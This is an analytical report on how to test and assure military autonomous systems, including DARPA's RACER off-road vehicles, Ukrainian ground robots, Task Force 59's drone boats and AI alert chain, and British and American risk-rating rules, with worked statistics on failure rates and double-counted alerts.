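Ditches are hard to see because they lie below the surface. A sensor two metres up and 20 metres from a ditch one metre wide can see only the top ten centimetres of the far wall. At five metres it can see 40 centimetres, but by then a fast vehicle can no longer stop in time. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) puts the safe speed for crossing a ditch at about 1 to 3 metres per second, compared with 7 to 10 for normal driving. A vehicle that fails to detect a ditch may therefore hit it at several times the safe speed. False detections will make the vehicle repeatedly slow down unnecessarily.

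Plants cause the opposite problem. Tall grass can look as solid as a wall to a laser scanner, although a two-ton vehicle can drive through it. But software that has learned to drive through grass may also do so when the grass hides a rock or a soldier lying down. The software also has no category for some other obstacles. Young said RACER's software had no category for barbed-wire fences.

Soldiers often work within a few metres of military vehicles, and civilians may be sheltering in unexpected places. A vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about 21 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for loose ground. It therefore has to recognise a person at that distance, even if only a helmet shows above the grass. It has to do this with its own computers because, as *AlphaTruck* (2026) points out, GPS and radio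 links are often unreliable off road.

### The RACER experiments

Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory entered teams in RACER. DARPA gave every team the same two-ton all-terrain vehicle with the same sensors and computers so it could compare their software.

The first of eight experiments took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, in March and April 2022. DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) reports more than 40 runs of about two miles each, at up to almost 20 miles per hour. The teams struggled most to recognise and avoid obstacles at higher speeds. Some of the rocks, bushes and ditches could wreck a vehicle but others could do little damage, so avoiding them all would have been safe but slow. DARPA chose a course with larger and steeper hills for the second experiment,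 at Camp Roberts that September.

In March 2023 the teams returned to Fort Irwin, and the vehicles drove with nobody on board for the first time, while a safety operator followed in another vehicle. According to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), they made more than 55 runs of roughly four to 11 miles and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours. They reached about 25 miles per hour but averaged only 10. That average was nearly twice the earlier limit, but slower than the roughly 17 miles per hour Young estimates for an Abrams tank, RACER's initial standard.

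The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, is better evidence that the software can cope with unfamiliar ground. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) states that neither of the two teams had worked in the area, seen data from it or practised there. They completed more than 30 runs and over 150 miles, at up to 30 miles per hour, and did equally well at night. DARPA also drove a 12-ton tracked vehicle for more than 30 miles, but it only followed set routes, so this was mainly a test of its steering and other controls.

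DARPA's accounts of these experiments do not say how many times a safety operator intervened by stopping the vehicle or taking over. DARPA reported that the vehicles needed less human interaction in the third experiment than before, but two interventions in 246 miles would show far more reliable autonomous driving than 200 would. The accounts mention no crashes or rollovers, which is weak evidence that none happened.

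In the academic trials reported in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), a robot needed seven interventions in 3.9 kilometres over six routes, or about one every 560 metres. On four of those routes, the researchers also tested simpler software that planned only the next stretch of ground. It needed 14 interventions, compared with two for the full system. They did not run the simpler software near quarry edges because they considered doing so too dangerous.

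Intervention rates from different teams are hard to compare because teams define interventions differently. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) counts an intervention whenever the vehicle commits to a route it would have to back out of, even if the vehicle is in no danger. A team that counted only near-crashes would report a lower rate for the same driving.

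### Autonomy and remote control in the field

RACER's software reached Army units in late 2025. In October, engineers at Fort Hood in Texas used the 12-ton vehicle to tow a rocket launcher that throws an explosive line across a minefield to clear a lane. In November, a cavalry squadron playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) reports that the vehicles crossed complex terrain that autumn without human intervention, but it gives no distances, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

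The vehicle at Fort Hood drove itself only part of the time. Soldiers could set waypoints for it to reach on its own or steer it with a video-game controller, according to Roaten in *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*. A report of a successful mission therefore needs to include how far the vehicle drove in each mode.

Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale, but mostly by remote control. Its defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly number rose from 7,511 to 31,769. The total is fairly credible because troops record each mission in a battlefield management system and specialists from a defence technology organisation check the results. The figure of about 80% in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots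 Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) is one battalion commander's estimate of the robots' share of a single army corps' supply work.

These numbers are strong evidence that ground robots can do useful work in a war, but they provide little evidence about autonomous driving because people did most of the steering. They also count only completed missions and omit failures and distances travelled.

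There is less evidence on casualty evacuation because the ministry's total combines evacuations with supply runs. In November the National Guard received a car-sized robot that can carry three wounded soldiers (Mukhina, *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger*, 2026). The same month, Ukraine held its first competition in evacuating the wounded by robot, as part of a tournament that included 20 military units (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Hosts First Competition on Evacuating the Wounded Using UGVs*, 2026). Neither report shows how often such vehicles get their passengers to safety alive.

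Some Ukrainian robots do drive themselves. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, which left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. This is an easier kind of autonomy than RACER's, because troops had already found and scanned a route. It may also stop working when a shell leaves a crater in the road.

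### What a trial without failures can prove

Suppose serious failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is *e* to the power −λ*n*. If λ is so high that this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean trial would be surprising, and testers can reject that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

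λ = 3/*n*

To show fewer than one serious failure per 10,000 kilometres, a vehicle therefore has to drive about 30,000 kilometres without one. If it fails once along the way, it has to drive about 47,000 kilometres in total.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For a vehicle with nobody on board, an army might accept one serious failure per 10,000 kilometres, which would take far less driving to demonstrate.

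The table applies the formula to three RACER experiments. It assumes that none of them had a serious failure, which DARPA has not said.

| Experiment | Approximate distance | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, Fort Irwin, 2022 | 80 miles (129 km) | One per 43 km |
| Third, Fort Irwin, 2023 | 246 miles (396 km) | One per 132 km |
| Fourth, Texas, 2023 | 150 miles (241 km) | One per 80 km |
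| All three together | 476 miles (766 km) | One per 255 km |

Even the combined distance is too short to rule out a rate of one serious failure every 255 kilometres, about 39 times the target rate. A vehicle that averaged one serious failure every 1,000 kilometres, ten times the target rate, would have had a 67 per cent chance of finishing the third experiment without one.

DARPA would have to repeat that experiment 76 times to reach 30,000 kilometres. It lasted 16 days, so at the same pace this would take more than three years. But the 12 vehicles averaged only about two hours of driving each over the whole experiment. If they drove ten hours a day at the same speed, they would cover 30,000 kilometres in about 16 days. An army can manage that much driving. It will have more trouble finding enough new terrain and persuading engineers not to change the software during the trials.

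### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the vehicle, its software and the ground stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. DARPA reports as an achievement that RACER's engineers can retrain a model in a day instead of weeks. That would help a unit arriving in unfamiliar country, but each retraining is also a software update. In Texas the teams could improve their software during the experiment, so even those 150 miles may have been driven by several versions of it.

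The vehicle can change as well. Young told Roaten that before the 12-ton vehicle first towed a trailer, engineers had to adjust its controls to keep both from flipping over. Kilometres driven without a trailer are poor evidence about that risk.

Test results from one terrain can still add some confidence in a vehicle's safety on another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a self-driving car's record in winter adds to confidence in the same car in summer. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about as much as 120 in summer. That figure assumes the assessors were already 90 per cent confident that summer was no more dangerous, because winter had more rain and darkness. An army moving its vehicles from the Mojave to a wet forest would have little basis for that assumption,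 so its old evidence would probably count for less.

**Test routes that are easier than real missions can make a vehicle look much safer than it is.** If a vehicle fails at one ditch in 500, it will fail about once in 5,000 kilometres on a test route with a ditch every ten kilometres, but about once in 500 kilometres on a mission with a ditch every kilometre. DARPA guarded against part of this problem by withholding all data about the test courses from the teams. But 55 runs over a limited number of courses probably crossed much of the same ground repeatedly, and testers learn less from a second pass over the same ditch than from a first pass over a new one.

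The formula also uses only distance, although engineers will have reviewed the design and tested the brakes before a vehicle leaves the workshop. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how to include such knowledge. An assessor might start 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this belief and updates them with the driving results.

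This is more realistic, but someone has to justify the 80 per cent. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Strigini agrees that the simple formula's assumptions are normally wrong but still finds it useful, because a claim that the evidence cannot support even under those ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. RACER's distances are too short to support any claim much stronger than one serious failure per 255 kilometres, even under the same assumptions.

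### How much simulation can add

A large computer cluster could simulate 30,000 kilometres of driving overnight, but the results would apply only to the simulated ground. In 2020 DARPA found that simulators had trouble with ground cover, soft soil and contact between vehicles and plants, and that developers still confirmed performance mainly in the real world. A simulator has to predict both what a bush looks like and whether a vehicle weighing several tons can push through it. DARPA started RACER-Sim, a companion programme, to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. An Intel-led team won one of its contracts, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA wants to move faster on autonomous off-road UGV simulation*.

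Simulators have improved since then, but they are still more useful for some parts of the problem than for others. Engineers can use them to simulate a thousand rollovers without damaging a vehicle. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) used both simulated trials and a full-size military buggy to study fast driving over rough ground. In the real trials, a safety driver was on board and the software already had a 3D model of the terrain and obstacles, so the trials tested whether it could control the buggy but not whether it could detect hazards such as ditches.

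Testers can also list the situations a vehicle might meet and measure how many they have covered. Full coverage means only that they tested everything on the list, so if nobody had thought of barbed wire, the vehicle could pass every test and then drive into a barbed-wire fence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an argument that scenario testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and for estimating the remaining risk.

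Testers can find out how far to trust a simulator by using it before each real run to predict where the vehicle will get stuck or need help. If it predicts 18 of 20 problems in the desert but only five of 20 in wet woodland, simulated desert driving should count for much more than simulated woodland driving. Testers can then concentrate their real driving where the simulator is least reliable. Because they chose those kilometres for their difficulty, they have to estimate how often a mission will cross such ground before putting the results into the formula.

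### When stopping is dangerous

On a test range, a vehicle that cannot determine how to proceed can stop and wait for its safety operator. Salako and Muhammad describe a form of run-time assurance for cars in which the "minimal-risk" fallback is often to stop.

Stopping may be the worst choice for a ground vehicle under fire. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022, but either figure shows that armies target these vehicles. Russian drones also defeated an assault by 28 armed Ukrainian robots (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

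A stuck robot can also put people in danger by bringing soldiers back onto the roads it was meant to keep them off. A photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows Ukrainian soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sandy ground near Kramatorsk in November.

Suppose a robot carries a wounded soldier five kilometres in 15 minutes. Each minute, enemy drones have a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying it if it is moving and a 2 per cent chance if it is standing still. A trip without stops has a 7 per cent risk of loss. If the robot stops five times for two minutes each while an operator checks a false alarm, the risk rises to 24 per cent. On a test range, the robot could make the same five stops and keep a perfect safety record.

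What counts as a serious failure therefore depends on the mission. On a supply run, stopping and losing a load of water might be acceptable. An evacuation vehicle may do better to move slowly towards cover or return along its own tracks than to stop. A vehicle that stops in a newly cleared lane through a minefield could trap everyone behind it, so it needs a way to get out of the lane. A vehicle moving among its own infantry should normally stop at once if it cannot tell whether someone is in front of it.

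Test logs should record whether the vehicle crashed, and where, why and for how long it stopped. Salako and Muhammad found that when records omit the type of failure, even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. To judge that, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had kept going.

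Testers should also trigger the fallback on purpose, for example by cutting the radio link at random points on the route and counting how often the vehicle reaches cover. The hardest case is an evacuation vehicle under fire whose sensors show something in the grass that may be a person. If the vehicle stops, its passenger may die, and if it goes on, it may run someone over. The commander who sends the vehicle should know whether it will stop in such a case, and should accept that risk before it leaves. Engineers should not settle the choice alone by picking a detection threshold.

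## Uncrewed vessels as sensors for AI analysis: Task Force 59

An uncrewed vessel can steer perfectly and still cause harm if it sends wrong information to people who act on it. The US Navy created Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to try out commercial drone boats and AI in the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. The boats film and track passing ships, software searches the results for unusual behaviour, and sailors decide what to investigate. An error on one boat can therefore pass through several programs and people before anyone acts on it.

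The Navy has too few crewed ships to watch the whole region. In October 2022 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the 5th Fleet, said that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Gulf and that no human could pick out the unusual ones, according to Military Times (2022).

Task Force 59's boats are gradually shifting from surveillance towards operational tasks, according to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states. In December 2025 the task force operated an attack drone that a warship launched in the Gulf, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM). The task force has had Saronic's Corsair drone boats in the region since late March 2026, and in June one of them picked up two soldiers whose helicopter had crashed off Oman. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three Corsairs carried out the July strike on Iran, but not which unit launched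 them. On 29 November American forces hit an uncrewed boat that they suspected of laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*. If alerts feed into decisions like that one, a false alert could lead to the deaths of a fishing boat's crew, whereas in 2022 it might have sent a patrol to look at the boat.

### From a camera at sea to a new order

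Commander Tim Hawkins, then the 5th Fleet's spokesman, described how the data travels in DefenseScoop's *How US Central Command's task forces are shaping the future*. The boats send pictures and video to the cloud and on to an operations centre, over a mesh network that lets vessels relay each other's data. AI at the centre collates and sifts the material, and a watchstander, the sailor on duty, decides what to do. Public descriptions do not specify which details the software keeps, and some could be lost at each step.

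In a hypothetical case, a drone boat films a dhow, a traditional wooden vessel, lying still near a shipping lane. Software on the boat marks the dhow as a possible threat with a score of 0.6. The Navy wants such software to select what to send when the radio link is weak, so that the boats do not clog the network. The link is weak in this case, so the boat sends only one cropped picture. The raw images stay on the boat, including frames that show the dhow's crew hauling in a net.

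The boat may also fail to report the condition of its sensors, such as salt on the camera lens. Lieutenant Luis Echeverria, who commanded the testing unit Task Group 59.1, told Navy Times (2025) that satellite navigation shows a boat in the wrong place in some of these waters. The unit was testing equipment that determines a boat's true position despite these errors. If the report does not show whether that equipment was working, nobody ashore can tell how far to trust the dhow's position.

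The picture passes through two other boats and reaches the centre 40 minutes later. If the system records only the arrival time, there is no record of when the boat filmed it. A dhow that set off at eight knots just after being filmed would be more than five nautical miles from its marked position on the map when the picture arrived.

At the centre, software combines the picture with other boats' data and open-source information, and shows the dhow as a red symbol. The symbol may look the same whether the confidence score is 0.6 or 0.95. Another program compares the dhow's behaviour with what is normal for that place and time, and raises an alert.

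The watchstander may have little time to question an alert. In 2023 the task force hoped that such alerts would let one sailor control up to 100 drones, according to Nextgov's *Navy’s 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI* (2023). If each drone produced one alert an hour, the sailor would have 36 seconds for each alert.

Suppose the watchstander asks an analyst, who writes "suspected smuggler". The watchstander then sends a faster drone boat to the scene, and its operator receives a position and those two words. An operator who expects a smuggler may think a man throwing a net overboard is dumping his cargo.

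### Published evidence on performance

Public sources contain much more about the amount of data the boats collect than about the accuracy of the alerts. By 2023, the task force's sensors had gathered about 40 million images, and its drones had operated for 55,000 hours. In the first weeks of the war on Iran, BlackSea's GARC boats logged more than 450 hours at sea, according to The Jerusalem Post. Cooper called the AI "pretty accurate" in 2022, but Military Times reports no figures to support this.

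The U.S. 4th Fleet has also used similar boats around the Caribbean. Saildrone, which makes wind- and solar-powered drone boats, reports that its vessels detected 116,000 unique contacts there. That count depends on how well the system recognises ships it has already seen, and it excludes ships the boats missed. In 2023, the fleet tested how well Saildrone's sensors detected surface targets, to work out how many boats it needed to find drug runners. *C4F’s Hybrid Fleet Completes Target Detection Test* (U.S. 4th Fleet, 2023) calls the test successful but does not give a detection rate.

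One of the few published identification rates comes from a manufacturer. Open Ocean Robotics' *Maritime Domain Awareness* reports that the company's boat identified the target vessel 80 per cent of the time over ten deployments in Digital Horizon, a Task Force 59 exercise in 2022. If that means eight successes in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 44 to 97 per cent. The company gives no false-alarm rate. Its own operators passed the sightings to the task force, so the figure probably reflects their skill as well as the software's performance.

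In the opinion piece *The Navy Is Making Progress on Unmanned Vessels*, Servello (2026) credits the task force with learning to integrate the vessels' sensors, although some experiments failed. The June rescue suggests that the boats are useful, but none of these sources measures how often the whole process, from camera to order, produces the right result.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose one vessel in 100 is a real threat and the detector is as accurate as the software in the failing-parts example, so an alert is 18 times as likely for a threat as for a harmless vessel. The odds that a vessel is a threat start at 1 to 99. One alert raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent, the same as in the parts example.

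A second, independent alert multiplies the odds by 18 again. They become 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent.

If the second alert is only a copy of the first, it would have arrived whether or not the vessel was a threat. It therefore adds no information, and the probability is still 15 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the copy for a separate sighting will wrongly believe that the vessel is probably a threat.

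Copies of a report can arise in several ways. One picture may reach the centre by two routes through the mesh network. An allied navy may receive an alert from the centre, enter it in its own system and send it back, so that it looks like confirmation. A false satellite position can make one dhow look like two, each with its own alert. The more details the chain has dropped, the harder these copies are to notice, because the time of observation and the name of the sensor would show that two reports match.

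Two boats that run the same model can also make the same mistake, even when they take separate pictures. Suppose the second boat repeats half of the first boat's false alarms and 95 per cent of its correct alerts. The second alert is then only 1.9 times as likely for a threat as for a harmless vessel, and it raises the probability of a threat from 15 to about 26 per cent. A radar or a human lookout would add more evidence than another camera with the same software.

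Real threats may also be much rarer. If only one in 1,000 vessels were a threat, a vessel flagged by two independent alerts would still have only about a 24 per cent probability of being one.

### How a false alert can seem to confirm itself

Alerts also determine where the boats go next, and therefore what data they collect. For example, two areas, east and west, might have equal traffic and no real threats, with five boats patrolling each. If every boat checks 200 vessels a week and wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, each area produces 50 alerts a week.

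One false alert in the east looks serious, and the commander moves four boats there from the west. The next week the east produces 90 alerts and the west ten. The east now looks nine times as dangerous, which seems to justify the move. If the commander then moves the last boat from the west too, the west will produce no alerts and will look safe on the map.

The software's baseline for normal behaviour can make this worse. Hawkins said the AI learns that baseline partly from historical data and open sources and partly from data the uncrewed boats collect. After the move, it would learn mostly from the east. If a new fishing season began in the west, the software might treat ordinary fishing boats as suspicious when the patrols returned.

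The boats can also change the behaviour they observe. An innocent skipper may speed away from an approaching uncrewed boat, and this looks like evasion. An opponent who understood the system could use a suspicious-looking dhow to draw attention to the east while laying mines in the west.

Public accounts describe no such case at Task Force 59, but nothing in the published design rules one out. A commander can guard against it by comparing the share of checked vessels that trigger alerts, which in the example stays at 5 per cent in both areas. The map should also show when a boat last watched each area, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for a lack of threats. A few boats should patrol randomly chosen routes to provide a sample that earlier alerts did not influence.

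### Records of origin, tests and a single owner

Separate assurance cases for the boat's navigation and the image software could both be sound and still miss these errors, which arise from how the two interact. The combined system needs its own assurance case for the claim that orders are based on reports that are accurate, current and counted only once.

To support that claim, each report needs a record of which sensor made the observation, when, from what position and in what condition, along with the model's version and score. Every copy and summary should keep the original observation's number so that the software at the centre can recognise duplicates. The record needs only a few hundred bytes, so even a weak radio link could carry it. The boat should keep the raw images for a time so that an analyst can ask for them. Connected systems can pass on a conclusion without the evidence behind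 it. This differs from the failure at Minab, where a correction never reached the target database because nothing connected the two systems.

These records would not reveal every shared mistake. If two boats misjudge the same dhow, each has still made its own observation, and an analyst could tell only from the matching model versions that both may be wrong for the same reason.

**Testers also have to test the whole chain together.** If a report passes through five links, and each handles 95 per cent of real threats correctly, only 77 per cent get through all five, assuming the failures are independent. Testing each link separately also cannot reveal double counting. NAVCENT's *Task Group 59.1 Conducts Digital Talon 3.0* (2024), a release from the Navy's Middle East headquarters, describes an exercise that tested communications between uncrewed systems beyond the horizon. Such tests are necessary,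 but a message that arrives intact may still duplicate another report.

To test the whole chain, testers could send out one boat that acts as a smuggler and several that behave normally, then compare the final orders with what each boat was doing. They could send one observation by two routes to see whether the analyst's estimate rises. They could also delay a message by 40 minutes or give a drone boat a false position, and check whether anyone notices.

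Some of the data must be kept out of training so that it can be used for testing. NAVCENT's *U.S., UAE Naval Forces Complete First-Ever Bilateral Unmanned Exercise* (2023) reports an officer's statement that the joint exercise had allowed the task force to train its AI further on new data. This probably improved the software, but the images used for training can no longer serve as a test.

The combined system also needs one owner who is responsible for the result and can demand records, approve changes and switch off an unreliable source. No single supplier can both correct double counting at the centre and make every boat report a dirty lens. Assigning responsibility is difficult when so many organisations supply the parts. The task force generally used drones that contractors owned and operated, and the Navy planned for partner countries to provide 80 boats in a fleet of 100.

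The Navy has begun to bring this work together, and in September 2026 it opened a centre in Virginia as a "single home" for its autonomous systems. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, wrote that much of the earlier work had "advanced independently within individual domains" (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). The centre will test systems in realistic conditions, including poor communications. The Navy has also appointed an executive to oversee the acquisition of robotic systems (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Neither the centre nor the executive is an obvious owner for a chain that sailors assemble and change in the Gulf. The 5th Fleet is better placed to own it, and the centre could independently review the fleet's evidence.

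### Testing a system that changes every week

Whole-chain tests take time, and Task Force 59 has deliberately worked quickly. In 2022 it took successive versions of its mesh network to sea, a week apart, with Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Israel and NATO allies, and it revised its boats every 60 to 90 days. By January 2024 it had operated more than 23 uncrewed systems, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1*. Even 23 systems make 253 possible pairs, so a full trial of every combination would delay equipment the fleet needs now.

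Echeverria also defends quick failures. Task Group 59.1's first mission, with a boat called Lightfish, failed, but later in 2024 an improved version sailed for 17 days and covered 600 nautical miles. However, a boat that stops is easier to notice than a map that counts one report twice, because the double counting makes the map appear to rest on more evidence.

The objection rules out a long formal trial after every change, but not a short test. The task force was already taking each version of its network to sea. The Army's Task Force 39, a similar unit, held exercises at least every two weeks to check that its tools were connected and exchanging data properly. If testers know the right answers in advance, they can use the same exercises to check whether the data is correct.

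After each change, testers could spend perhaps an hour replaying 20 recorded reports that include duplicates, old sightings and false positions. Twenty reports are enough to expose a fault that occurs every time, such as counting every copy as a new sighting, but too few to show that occasional errors are rare. Testers could also do a live run with a decoy boat every two weeks, and a full exercise before the fleet uses the chain for something more dangerous.

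Until a new combination has passed testing, its owner can limit how people use its alerts. Nobody would have wanted to hold back the Corsair for a test in June while two soldiers were in the water. People could likewise use an untested combination's alerts to send a patrol to look at a dhow, but they should not count those alerts as evidence for a strike until someone has checked the original images.

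## How British and American rules set the depth of review

After a change, a chain of drone boats and analysis software like Task Force 59's might need an hour of replayed reports or months of trials. Official rules increasingly tie that decision to risk. Britain's Ministry of Defence rates each AI project and sends the riskiest ones to its most senior officials. The Pentagon has a safety standard that rates software by how much harm it could cause and how much control it has, and a separate directive for weapons that choose their own targets. Software that only recommends targets can still make errors that kill people. The British rules clearly cover such software, but it may fall outside the American weapons review.

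### Britain's risk ratings

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. Its definition of AI includes programs that follow rules written by people, which the Pentagon's test guidebook treats as ordinary software. Its examples include object recognition for surveillance, learned controllers for autonomous vehicles, language models for personnel work, and tools that plan logistics or propose courses of action. It excludes search engines, predictive text and, if their output carries little risk, common office tools. A chatbot that rewords emails would therefore be exempt, but the same chatbot would be covered if a unit used it to calculate how much ammunition a convoy can carry.

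The ministry warns that errors in software that only produces information can be subtler than errors in a vehicle, because the output is usually not physical. When AI advises an operator, the project team should identify the operator's other sources of information and where those sources get it. For a targeting tool, the team might find that every source draws on the same database.

Each use of AI gets a rating that combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project:

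| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A project can therefore reach a minister even if its budget is too small to require it. AI that helps to apply force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. If a system in service behaves outside its acceptable limits, its users must stop using it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

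The rating's weakness is that it uses residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. Suppose a targeting tool proposes the wrong building once in 100 recommendations. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of these errors, one wrong building gets through in every 2,000 recommendations. If they catch only 20 per cent, one gets through in every 125, or 16 times as many. A team that assumes 95 per cent could give its project a lower rating and send it to a less senior approver before anyone has tested the reviewers. The ministry could avoid this by using the risk before safeguards to choose the approver, and the residual risk to decide whether the project may go ahead.

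JSP 936 offers a benchmark for dependability but no scale. When AI replaces a person, its developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. Maven's old accuracy figures were well below those of human analysts, so it would have failed this comparison. A tool that matched the analysts' average accuracy could still be more dangerous if it repeated one mistake across hundreds of targets, so the comparison should cover the pattern of errors as well as their number.

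Some of the most relevant provisions are recommendations. In JSP 936, "must" means an action is compulsory and "should" means it is good practice. Teams must monitor how well their AI performs. When the AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert "should" make additional checks on its output. A project could therefore omit the expert's checks on a targeting tool and still meet every compulsory requirement on this point, although the approver might object.

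### What the ministry reports about practice

The UK Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 at its launch as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that could not meet a requirement were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A year later, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised statements from the senior officers responsible for AI in 17 defence organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force. It says the work is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI.

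The organisations manage risks at the lowest appropriate level to keep development fast, but novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may go up to ministers. The senior officers make sure that procedures exist, while specialists test and certify the systems. All the statements identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge. The shortage weakens the rating system in particular, because JSP 936 calls for a separate team to verify a learned model with its own data, and an organisation with few people who understand the model will struggle to keep that team independent.

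The report contains no count of projects at each rating and no example of a project that an approver refused or stopped. It is therefore good evidence that the ministry has appointed people and written procedures, but weak evidence that the ratings change what gets built. The reported shortage of specialists is more credible than the report's praise for progress, because the ministry had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

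More detailed guidance has begun to appear. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the ministry's AI centre with templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which cover the system around it. The handbook also sets out how a development team should escalate problems. A system card would be the natural place to record that a tool's reviewers all rely on one database.

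### How the American safety standard rates software

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the source of the terms "hazard" and "mishap", takes a different approach. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability. They can measure how fast a pump wears out, but they cannot easily estimate the probability of a software failure, because a program fails whenever it receives an input it can't handle. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools.

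Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe how engineers set the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing the software needs. Engineers first determine how much control the software has over a hazard they have already identified. They combine this with the severity of the possible mishap to find the level of rigour. After completing the required analysis and testing, they use the results to reassess the risk.

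Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause death or permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could cause someone to miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one would cause less harm than that. The table gives the level of rigour for each combination, with 1 the most demanding.

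| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it controls hardware, and nobody can step in in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone else must complete its commands, or it informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
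| Influential: it informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They may skip the code analysis at level 2, and the design analysis as well at level 3. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires neither analysis nor tests.

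A programme that skips the work can still field its system, but the hazard is then rated by default as high risk at level 1, serious at level 2, medium at level 3 and low at level 4. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, only a service's top acquisition executive can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a serious one, and the programme's own manager can accept a medium or low one. Skipping the work at level 1 or 2 therefore requires approval from someone more senior than the programme's manager.

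**A boat's collision avoidance** is easy to classify. The severity is catastrophic because a collision can kill a rower. The software is autonomous if nobody can stop the boat in time, and semi-autonomous if watchers with a stop control have time to act. Both cases require level 1, so adding watchers does not reduce the developer's work.

A parts forecast can fall almost anywhere in the table. If it predicts failures of cabin lights, level 4 is enough. If it only adds inspections of a helicopter's gearbox, it is influential, because the scheduled inspection remains. That makes it level 3, since a gearbox failure can kill the crew. If the same software replaces the scheduled inspection, there may be no other way to find a fault it misses. The redundant and influential categories then no longer fit, and an assessor should probably choose semi-autonomous, which means level 1.

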